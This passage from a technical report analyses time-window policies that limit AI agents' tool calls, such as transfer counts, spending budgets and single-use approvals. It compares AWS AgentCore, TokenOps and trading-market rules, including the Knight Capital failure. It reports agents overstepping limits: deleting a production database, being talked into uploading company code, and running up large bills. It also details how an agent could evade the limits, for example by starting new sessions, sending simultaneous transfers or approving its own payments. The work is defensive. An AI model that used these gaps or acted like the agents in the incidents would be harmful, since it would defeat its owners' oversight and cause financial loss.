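| formerly within 5m φ | P_≤5 φ | φ was true at some event in the last five minutes |
| φ since within 1h ψ | φ S_≤60 ψ | ψ was true in the last hour, and φ has been true since |
| count | CNT | the number of matching events in a window |
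| sum | SUM | the total of one field over those events |

All four use sliding windows.

### At most three transfers in five minutes

AWS's examples use an agent that can look up an account balance, transfer money and list past transactions. The first rule forbids a transfer if the number of transfer requests in the last five minutes is more than three. With "request" for an authorised transfer request, the rule is

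G ¬C⁴_≤5 request

where C⁴ means "at least four". The gateway evaluates the rule at the current request, which is already part of the history, so the request counts itself. The first three transfers bring the count to 1, 2 and 3, and the gateway refuses the fourth. An author who expects the count to cover only earlier transfers would write "at least three", and the agent would get two.

The same feature breaks a one-minute cool-down. Each request matches itself, so a policy that forbids transfers whenever P_≤1 request is true forbids every transfer. AWS's version checks for a response instead, which the current request does not have yet.

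Refused attempts should not use up the allowance, because the gateway records them as errors and the rule counts requests. The table shows how this affects an agent that keeps trying.

| Minute | Count without refusals | Decision | Count with refusals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | allow | 1 | allow |
| 1 | 2 | allow | 2 | allow |
| 2 | 3 | allow | 3 | allow |
| 3 | 4 | refuse | 4 | refuse |
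| 4 | 4 | refuse | 5 | refuse |
| 5.5 | 3 | allow | 5 | refuse |
| 6.5 | 3 | allow | 5 | refuse |

If refusals counted, an agent that retried every minute would lock itself out for as long as it kept trying. AWS's example sequences for this rule don't include a retry after a refusal, so an owner should test that case. A transfer that the gateway authorises and the bank then rejects counts, because its request stays in the history.

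An owner can also deliberately write rules that depend on refusals. Another AWS example forbids transfers for three minutes after the gateway refuses a balance lookup. However, the rule matches every error, including tool failures, so an outage of the lookup tool would also block transfers.

### A budget and a single-use approval

The second rule limits the total amount. It forbids a transfer if the amounts requested in the last five minutes, including the current one, add up to 3,000 or more:

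G ∀s. [SUM_a a. P_≤5 (request(a) ∧ tp(i))](s) → s < 3000

As in MonPoly, the position tp(i) keeps two equal transfers from merging into one. If the agent tries to make transfers of 1,000 each, the gateway allows two and refuses the third, because the total would reach exactly 3,000. The agent can still transfer 900, for example, because the sum doesn't include the refused amount.

The five-minute window makes this a weak limit on its own. A 63-hour weekend contains 756 such windows, so if amounts are in whole dollars, the agent could transfer up to 756 × 2,999 dollars, or about 2.27 million. Another AWS example has a 24-hour window and a threshold of 60,000, which would keep the weekend total below 180,000 dollars. Both rules rely on the amount field, so if the transfer tool accepted negative amounts, a transfer of −2,000 would let the agent transfer another 2,000. The owner should forbid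 negative amounts with an ordinary Cedar condition.

The third rule makes an approval valid for one transfer. It permits a transfer if an approval came within the last hour and no transfer has finished since:

(¬response) S_≤60 approve

Suppose an approval comes at minute 0 and the agent completes a transfer at minute 2. A second transfer at minute 10 fails the condition, and the agent needs a new approval. An approval that the agent doesn't use expires after an hour. The rule checks for a response, as in the cool-down, so it doesn't need the strict "since" of the earlier single-use formula.

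In AWS's example, the "approval" is a balance lookup that the agent can run itself, so an owner who copied the rule unchanged would let the agent approve its own transfers. The formula also doesn't compare the approval with the transfer, so one approval covers any amount to any account. The share-sale example fixes both problems by checking the tool's answer and matching the details of the sale.

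### Three transfers at the same time

Rules that depend on responses can fail when an agent sends several calls at once. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent with a 5,000-dollar cap that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any of them finishes. A rule that adds the current amount to the completed transfers would block the third if they came one after another, but it allows all three here because none has completed.

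| Transfer | Completed amount plus this one | Decision | All requested amounts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2,000 | allow | 2,000 | allow |
| second | 2,000 | allow | 4,000 | allow |
| third | 2,000 | allow | 6,000 | refuse |

The two policies differ only in whether they say "response" or "request", and the one that says "response" lets 6,000 dollars through. The loss can be much larger, because if m transfers are in progress at once, each can use the whole cap M, for a total of m × M. Ten simultaneous transfers of 5,000 dollars each would take 50,000 dollars out of the account.

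AWS's cool-down and single-use approval also check for responses, so they have the same gap. Two transfers sent together after one approval both meet the condition, since neither has finished. AWS notes that the gateway records a response shortly after the call completes, and advises waiting for the approval's response before starting the transfer. But the same delay means a second transfer can still pass just after the first completes.

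For the cool-down, the owner can count requests and forbid a transfer when C²_≤1 request is true. The first of two simultaneous transfers then passes and the second does not, and the minute runs from the start of the previous transfer instead of its end. For the approval, the owner can again number approvals and forbid a second request with the same number, which requires tools that handle the extra field.

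Counting requests also has a drawback. If the bank rejects a transfer of 2,000 dollars, the amount stays in the sum until it leaves the window, even though no money moved. Subtracting errors from requests would create a bigger problem. A refused call leaves an error with no matching request, so an agent could ask for a transfer of a million dollars, be refused, and have a million dollars subtracted from its total.

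*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents that handles this by making reservations. Before it calls an outside service, the runtime records the intended action and reserves the limited authority that the action needs. It then sends the call and settles the reservation when it knows the outcome. With the 5,000-dollar cap, the first two transfers would reserve 4,000 dollars, leaving too little for the third. If the bank clearly rejected the second transfer, its 2,000 dollars could become available again and the agent could retry the third.

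The difficult case is a crash after the runtime has sent the call but before it has received the result. Zhang's runtime marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the call. If the service supports receipt lookups, the runtime can check the outcome later. For a spending cap, the cautious choice is to keep the reservation until the outcome is known. The token budgets in *Bounded Autonomy* follow the same principle.

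Zhang reports that the full runtime passed all 33 of its task and safety tests, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases of each kind. These tests cover permissions and data flows as well as budgets, so they don't measure how much the reservations contribute.

### A new session restarts the count

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each *session*, a series of calls with the same session ID. The caller chooses this ID and sends it with each request. A limit of three transfers in five minutes therefore allows three in each session. AWS says the limit "is not a security control against a determined caller".

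Suppose the company in the invented example caps its agent at 20 payments an hour. The gateway refuses the 21st payment at minute 308. If the agent then starts a new session, its remaining four payments go through and the account loses all 9,600 dollars. If the agent starts a new session for every payment, the count in each session never exceeds one.

If the owner has set any temporal policies, the gateway rejects requests without the ID, so the agent cannot avoid the rules by leaving it out.

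A new session starts with an empty history, which weakens only rules that block a call because of earlier events, such as rate limits, budgets and cool-downs. With no payments in the history, every rate limit on payments allows the next one. A rule that requires an approval refuses the call, because the new history contains none.

How serious this is depends on what "the caller" is. Often an ordinary program sends the agent's calls and sets the session ID, and the language model cannot change it. The limit then holds as long as that program sends the correct ID and starts a new session only when the owner wants it to. But a coding agent that writes and runs its own network requests could send a new ID. It is safest for a program outside the agent's control to assign one session to each bank account, so that all agents paying from that account share a history.

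When an owner adds or edits a temporal policy, AgentCore also invalidates the engine's open sessions. The next call in such a session fails, and the agent's software has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS's reason is that the recorded history no longer matches the rules. But this gives the agent a new allowance even when the owner is tightening a limit in response to misbehaviour. If the agent has just made 20 payments and the owner lowers the hourly limit to 10, the agent can immediately make 10 more. To prevent this, the owner should block payments by other means until the old window has passed.

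The history can also have gaps. AWS requires the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and region for temporal policies to control the agent's actions. If a call passes through the owner's server, that server must forward a token that AWS uses to connect the steps of a session.

### At least a day between approval and deployment

AWS allows up to 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a maximum window of 24 hours. The 24-hour maximum allows a limit of 20 payments an hour but not one of 100 payments a week.

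The rule that an approval must be at least a day old, P_≥1440 approve, doesn't fit either, because it needs a window that ends a day ago and every Dogwood window ends now. The closest match, "formerly within 24h", means P_≤1440 approve, which requires an approval at most a day old. On the company's trace, the gateway would refuse release A, which complies because its approval is 24 and a half hours old at the deployment. It would allow release B, which is too early because its approval is 20 hours old.

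Two operators together can enforce a shorter wait:

P_≤1440 approve ∧ ¬P_≤1380 approve

This requires an approval in the last 24 hours but none in the last 23. The agent must wait 23 hours and then has one hour to deploy. Release A, approved at 10:00 on Monday, could go live between 09:00 and 10:00 on Tuesday, so the deployment at 10:30 would be too late. A four-hour delay would leave 20 hours to deploy, and a 24-hour delay would leave none.

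In MFOTL, nesting can extend the reach of a window. Let "tick" be a harmless tool call that the agent's software makes every hour. The formula

¬P_≤1440 approve ∧ P_≤1440 (tick ∧ P_≤1440 approve)

means that nobody has approved the release in the last day, but that somebody had done so in the day before some recent tick. It is true for almost another day once the approval is more than 24 hours old. This uses all three permitted operators, and the windows no longer end at the present only because the formula has an event to step back to. AWS's examples don't nest "formerly" in this way, so an owner would have to check that AgentCore accepts it. The session would also have to stay open for more than a day, and any policy change in that time would erase the approval.

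A more robust solution keeps the approvals outside the gateway. The company's release system can store the time of each approval and offer a lookup tool that returns "eligible" once 24 hours have passed. A Dogwood policy then permits a deployment only if the tool has returned "eligible" for the same release within the last five minutes. This works across sessions and accounts for revocations, except those made in the five minutes after the lookup. But the release system's ordinary program code then implements the 24-hour delay, as with the airline's cancellation rule in the Agent-C experiment, and Dogwood enforces only the requirement for a recent "eligible" result.

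A rule that requires approval from two different people is also harder to write than it seems. AWS's "count" counts events, not people, so a rule that requires two approvals accepts two from the same manager. According to InfoQ, the open-source language has an operator that counts distinct values, but AWS's documentation for the gateway doesn't list it.

The gateway also can't make an agent meet a deadline, because it can refuse calls but not cause them. AWS plans to add conditions to the language about what must eventually happen, as well as windows tied to clock times, which would allow fixed windows such as a budget per calendar day.

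### Checking the policies before use

Cedar has tools that analyse a set of policies mathematically, for instance to check whether any request could get past them. At Dogwood's release in August, these tools did not support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why the team created a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

An owner can easily need such a check. One of AWS's examples permits a balance lookup only after a recent transfer, while the single-use rule permits a transfer only after a balance lookup. Each works with the companion policies that AWS recommends, but if an owner put only these two in one engine, the agent could never look up a balance or make a transfer, because each action would require the other to happen first. A reviewer might notice the conflict if there were only two rules, but could easily miss it among 25.

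In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to check agents' policies before they take effect. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and records. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and ways an agent could reach resources it shouldn't. It can also show which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. After approval, it installs the policies in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box.

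CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who says that the solver works through every order in which an agent could call its tools, that rules can depend on what has already happened in the task, and that some questions remain inconclusive. This goes well beyond checking single requests, but it doesn't establish that Greenlight can analyse measured time windows, counts and sums, which are harder to reason about than order alone. Until AWS documents that it can, an owner should assume that the August restriction still applies to all three and test temporal policies on sample sequences.

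In log-only mode, AgentCore's gateway records the decision a policy would have produced, without blocking anything. It also reports how long it spends evaluating temporal policies, which is useful because this time can grow with the length of the history. AWS's documentation gives no typical values for this time.

### Limits on requests, tokens and connections

The gateway also has a separate system of rate limits that doesn't use Dogwood. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes limits on requests per second or minute, language-model tokens per minute, and calls in progress at once.

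In AWS's example, each caller may make 300 requests and use 50,000 tokens a minute. The gateway identifies the caller by the user name in a signed login token, not by a session ID, so a new session does not restart the count. An agent would need a second user name to get a second allowance. Counting by user name closes the main gap in the temporal policies, but only for short windows. A limit of one payment a minute still allows 60 an hour, three times what the invented company wants.

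These limits are still useful alongside Dogwood's. Allowing only one call in progress at a time largely removes the problem of simultaneous transfers, although responses are still recorded late. Setting the request limit to zero blocks matching calls within 30 seconds, so after a policy change an owner can pause payments until the old window runs out.

The gateway checks a request limit before it forwards a call, but it can only partly check a token limit then, because the length of a model's answer isn't known in advance. It estimates the input tokens beforehand and adds the true total when the answer is complete. If an agent sends ten calls at once, each with 1,000 input tokens and an answer of 8,000, the gateway estimates 10,000 tokens but the calls use 90,000, well over the limit of 50,000. AWS acknowledges that usage can temporarily exceed the limit. As in the transfer example, this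 happens because the amount is known only after the call has finished. Reserving the maximum length of each answer would prevent the overrun.

A different AWS product, Amazon Bedrock Gateway, enforces dollar limits on language model spending. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that companies in the gateway's restricted preview can set a limit for each user, group or role, and that once the limit is reached, the gateway blocks requests before they reach a model.

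### One budget for a whole run

Microsoft's open-source system TokenOps limits spending by task instead of by caller. It gives each *run*, meaning all the work on one task from the first model call to the last, a single budget in dollars. A run may involve several agents with different passwords and providers, so a separate limit on each password might not cap the run's total cost. TokenOps labels every model call with its run's ID and adds the cost to a shared record.

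When Microsoft tested an early version, it found out why agents must share the record. One agent searched the web and passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them. The run had a budget of 2 dollars, but each agent ran in its own process and counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend 4 dollars and still pass every check. Ten agents could have spent 20 dollars. AgentCore's sessions have the same fault, although in Microsoft's test no one had to exploit it.

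An agent's copy of the shared record may be out of date. In strict mode, TokenOps reads the shared total before each call, which takes a round trip over the network. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared record just after the call. If 50 cents remain and two agents start a call at the same moment, each may see 50 cents in its copy and spend it. Such overspending may be acceptable for calls that cost a few cents, but not for payments.

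Before each call, TokenOps also checks whether the most expensive possible answer would exceed the remaining budget. If so, it limits the length of the answer or stops the run. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and can tell the agent to answer with what it has. A run that reaches its budget stays stopped until a person resumes it.

| | Dogwood in AgentCore | AgentCore's rate limits | TokenOps |
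|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | tool calls and amounts | requests, tokens, calls in progress | cost of model use |
| Separate allowance for each | session | caller, in AWS's example | run |
| Period | up to 24 hours | a second or a minute | the whole run |
| Evidence | documentation | documentation | documentation and 27 trials |

Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials with two existing agent systems, one that operates a web browser and one in which several agents write software. Compared with no controls, TokenOps lowered the average cost per run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents (79 percent). The number of runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26 of 27.

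The second result partly follows from the design, since a system that enforces a budget will keep more runs within it. The fact that 26 runs also finished is more informative, because TokenOps could have met the budget by stopping them. But the trials didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and a cheaper model told to wrap up may give worse ones. They also didn't compare TokenOps with a plain spending cap, so it isn't clear how much the warnings and cheaper models add beyond the cap.

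The trials concern the cost of computation in short runs. They don't test an agent that can start new runs, which would get a new budget each time, as AgentCore's callers get a new allowance with each session. They also don't show how often a time window on payments or deployments prevents harm. The longest record on that question comes from automated systems that acted too fast for people to intervene, such as those in financial markets.

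## Incidents and rules from fast automated systems

Trading firms let software send orders to stock exchanges much faster than their staff can check them, and several rules now limit what that software may send. In the best-documented failure, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, the fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

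SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they triggered Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

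In processing 212 small customer orders, the faulty code in SMARS sent millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades, about 89,000 a minute or 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and having sold short another $3.15 billion. The final loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, when there were only 212 and nothing looked wrong. None compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. A gateway for an AI agent has the same weakness if it checks calls before they reach a script that turns one call into thousands.

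Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. The firm's main risk tool was a monitor in the sense used here, so it couldn't enforce limits. It also sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

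From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While SMARS kept trading, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

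### What a cap on orders would have allowed

If Knight had limited SMARS to 1,000 orders in any minute, SMARS could have sent at most 45 × 1,000 = 45,000 orders in 45 minutes. The table compares three caps with what happened. It uses the 4 million trades, at an average loss of 115 dollars each, because the SEC gives the number of orders only as "millions".

| Cap per minute | Most orders in 45 minutes | Share of 4 million | Estimated loss in dollars |
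|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,500 | 0.1% | 0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 45,000 | 1.1% | 5.2 million |
| 10,000 | 450,000 | 11% | 52 million |
| none | about 4 million | 100% | 460 million |

These estimates are rough. One order can lead to several trades, which would make the loss per order higher. But Knight's own trading moved prices against it, and fewer orders would have moved them less. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

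The table's figures also hold only if people would have stopped SMARS in the same 45 minutes, but a slower fault can be harder to notice. If a cap of 1,000 orders a minute had kept people from noticing the problem until the market closed, six and a half hours after opening, SMARS could have sent 390,000 orders and lost about 45 million dollars. A rate limit should therefore alert somebody when it starts refusing orders. At the rate SMARS sent orders on 1 August, a cap of 1,000 would have started refusing them in under a second.

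Choosing the cap would have been difficult because SMARS normally handled around 1 percent or more of all trading in listed US shares. A cap of 100 a minute would probably have blocked ordinary customers. Limiting the child orders for each parent order avoids this problem. With at most 100 per parent, 212 parents could have produced no more than 21,200 child orders, however busy the router was. The counter that Knight had moved was stricter, because it would have stopped each order at the size the customer asked for. MFOTL can express this counter as a sum of traded shares, grouped by parent order, with no time window.

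### The American and European rules

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because they duplicate other orders or exceed a price or size limit, either individually or "over a short period of time".

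The rule doesn't set the length of the period or the limits, so each broker has to choose them. It requires the broker to keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. Keeping an agent's gateway outside the agent likewise prevents the agent from loosening its limits.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data for live quotes, and it then fixed only that system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

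The European rules are more specific about counting. Article 15 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. A message can submit, change or cancel an order. With times in seconds and a limit of k messages in any second, the rule is

G ¬Cᵏ⁺¹_<1 (submit ∨ change ∨ cancel)

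The article lets the firm choose both k and the length of the window. Article 18 in the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) similarly requires exchanges to limit the number of orders each member sends per second, which adds a variable for the member to the formula.

Article 15 also requires a firm to include orders in its calculations as soon as it sends them. This is the safer choice in the example of the three simultaneous transfers. Knight's position limits did not count orders that were still outstanding.

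A further requirement in Article 15 works differently from a rate limit. A firm must count how often it has applied a trading strategy and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it on again. Let run(s) mean that the system applies strategy s, and enable(s) that the staff member re-enables it:

G ∀s. ∀n. [CNT_i i. (¬enable(s)) S (run(s) ∧ tp(i))](n; s) → n ≤ k

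CNT counts the runs of s that no "enable" has followed, and the formula limits this count to k. None of the formula's operators has a time interval, so old runs never expire and only a person can restore the allowance. As with a fixed budget, the possible loss therefore doesn't grow with the response time. For Knight, a halt after 1,000 child orders would have cost around $115,000 at the average loss per order, compared with $5.2 million under a cap of 1,000 a minute.

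The result depends on what the firm counts as a run. If Knight had counted parent orders, its total would have been 212, and a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the system. The person who re-enables the system also has to find the cause first, or the same fault can continue for another k runs.

### Orders that would reduce risk

A limit on actions can also block the actions that would repair the damage. The European message limit covers cancellations, so a firm whose program has sent too many orders may use up its allowance and be unable to cancel them. Knight also had to trade to close its unwanted positions. If a cap had held its mistaken orders to 1,000 a minute for 45 minutes, reversing them in orders of the same size under the same cap would have taken another 45 minutes, while prices kept moving.

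This is a serious objection only to a single cap on everything. The firm can give cancellations their own allowance, so that a burst of new orders can't use it up. Exempting cancellations completely would be riskier, because a program can also get stuck in a loop that cancels orders. The firm could exempt any order that shrinks an existing position, but this requires an accurate record of the position, including orders still on their way, and Knight's monitor was inaccurate when such a record would have been needed.

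Article 15 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This process may be too slow for thousands of corrections, though it works for a few large ones.

The same problem comes up with software releases. If an agent is limited to three deployments a day and the third is faulty, the limit shouldn't stop it from restoring the previous version. Rollbacks need a separate allowance, and the gateway must check that a call named "rollback" actually restores an earlier release.

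### Evidence from supervisors

In 2024, after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how trading firms applied these controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

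The briefing addresses the fault that caused Knight's losses. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders as well as each individual order, specifically to catch loops. Each child order can be within the limits while the total exceeds the parent order. ESMA also says that traders must not be able to get around a block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. An agent with a limit on single payments could get around it just as easily by splitting a payment.

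ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override alone, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold and let them continue. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again. That effort may make a person stop and think, but an agent can easily repeat a call, although the agents in the AgentLTL experiment rarely did. For agents, the soft threshold should therefore alert a person instead of asking the agent to confirm.

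None of this evidence measures how much harm the limits prevent. ESMA's findings are supervisors' judgements about whether firms had suitable controls, not a comparison of losses with and without them. Firms are supposed to record how often each control triggers, but a trigger may have stopped a disaster, a harmless mistake or a valid order. To measure the harm prevented, someone would have to work out what each blocked order would have done, and few firms have a reason to publish that.

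Case records also can't show how often limits succeed or how often they block legitimate business, because investigators write them about failures. The Knight order establishes how fast the loss grew and which controls were missing. But if another broker's limit stopped a similar loop after a thousand orders, there was probably no investigation and no public record.

### A runaway loop and a slow leak

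The published cases about AI agents are less detailed than the SEC's order, and often second-hand. The closest to Knight appears in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts this case, which involved no attacker. A financial company had an agent that corrected errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record and made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, which cost about 50,000 dollars and disrupted live transactions.

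Calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a limit of 100 calls an hour would have held the first hour's bill to roughly $333. At more than 250 calls a minute, the agent would have reached that limit within 24 seconds. But the limit would have allowed another 100 calls every hour, so over a 63-hour weekend without supervision, the agent could have made 6,300 calls costing $21,000. If the gateway had disabled the agent after 100 failed attempts until a person re-enabled it, as Article 15 requires for trading strategies, the bill would have stayed near $333. Churchill likewise argues that the company needed a ceiling that stops the agent rather than a dashboard that reports the bill later.

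Neither limit would have undone changes the agent had already made. The agent could write directly to the billing databases, where one wrong entry can disrupt a transaction even if the calls are cheap.

Other agents waste money more slowly. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the chief executive of the software company Maxio describes an agent that wasted 1,000 dollars over a weekend. Spread over 48 hours, that is about 21 dollars an hour. At that rate, an hourly cap of 50 dollars would not have been triggered, but a daily cap of 100 dollars would have limited the loss to about 200 dollars. The right window depends on how fast the loss grows, so an owner needs caps over more than one window.

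### One call, or five

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a customer's production database, the one in live use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. A rate limit would not have helped, because a single command can delete a whole database. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that the agent cannot delete production data while it is working on new code.

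A second example is a security test described in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mandiant's testers convinced a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. The assistant copied sensitive code repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account on GitHub, a site the company had approved. A single upload can disclose an entire repository, and blocking later uploads doesn't undo that. The useful rule here would restrict which account the assistant may upload to, and it would not need to refer to time.

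Some expensive actions look harmless when they happen. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an operator who asked an agent to scan a small hobby network, a job that a server costing 5 to 10 dollars a month could have done. The agent started five large cloud servers without a cost ceiling or human approval, and the bill reached 6,531 dollars in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to 1,894 dollars.

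A limit of 20 server launches an hour would have allowed all five. The charges accrued after the launches, so the gateway would have needed to limit spending or require approval for servers above a certain size. A deadline requiring each server to shut down within an hour unless a person extended it would also have limited how long the charges could grow, provided that the enforcer could shut the servers down itself.

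### Limits that multiply

All of these cases involve one agent, but companies increasingly run many at once. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents took part in the same attack on another company's systems. If each agent had had its own limit, the total allowed would have grown with the number of agents. At 20 calls an hour each, 500 agents can make 10,000 calls an hour. Under separate limits, starting new agents has the same effect as starting new sessions in AgentCore.

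The same issue applies to Knight's eight servers. If Knight had capped each server at 1,000 orders a minute, the one faulty server could have sent 1,000 a minute. After the technology team spread the fault to the other seven, the total could have risen to 8,000 a minute without any server exceeding its limit.

The trading rules deal with this by requiring combined limits. The American thresholds apply to each customer and to the broker as a whole, and Article 15 calls for controls on individual traders, trading desks and the entire firm where appropriate. An owner of ten agents could similarly limit each agent to 20 payments an hour and all of them together to 50. The total stays at 50 however many agents she adds, and one runaway agent can use at most 20 of those payments, leaving 30 for the others.
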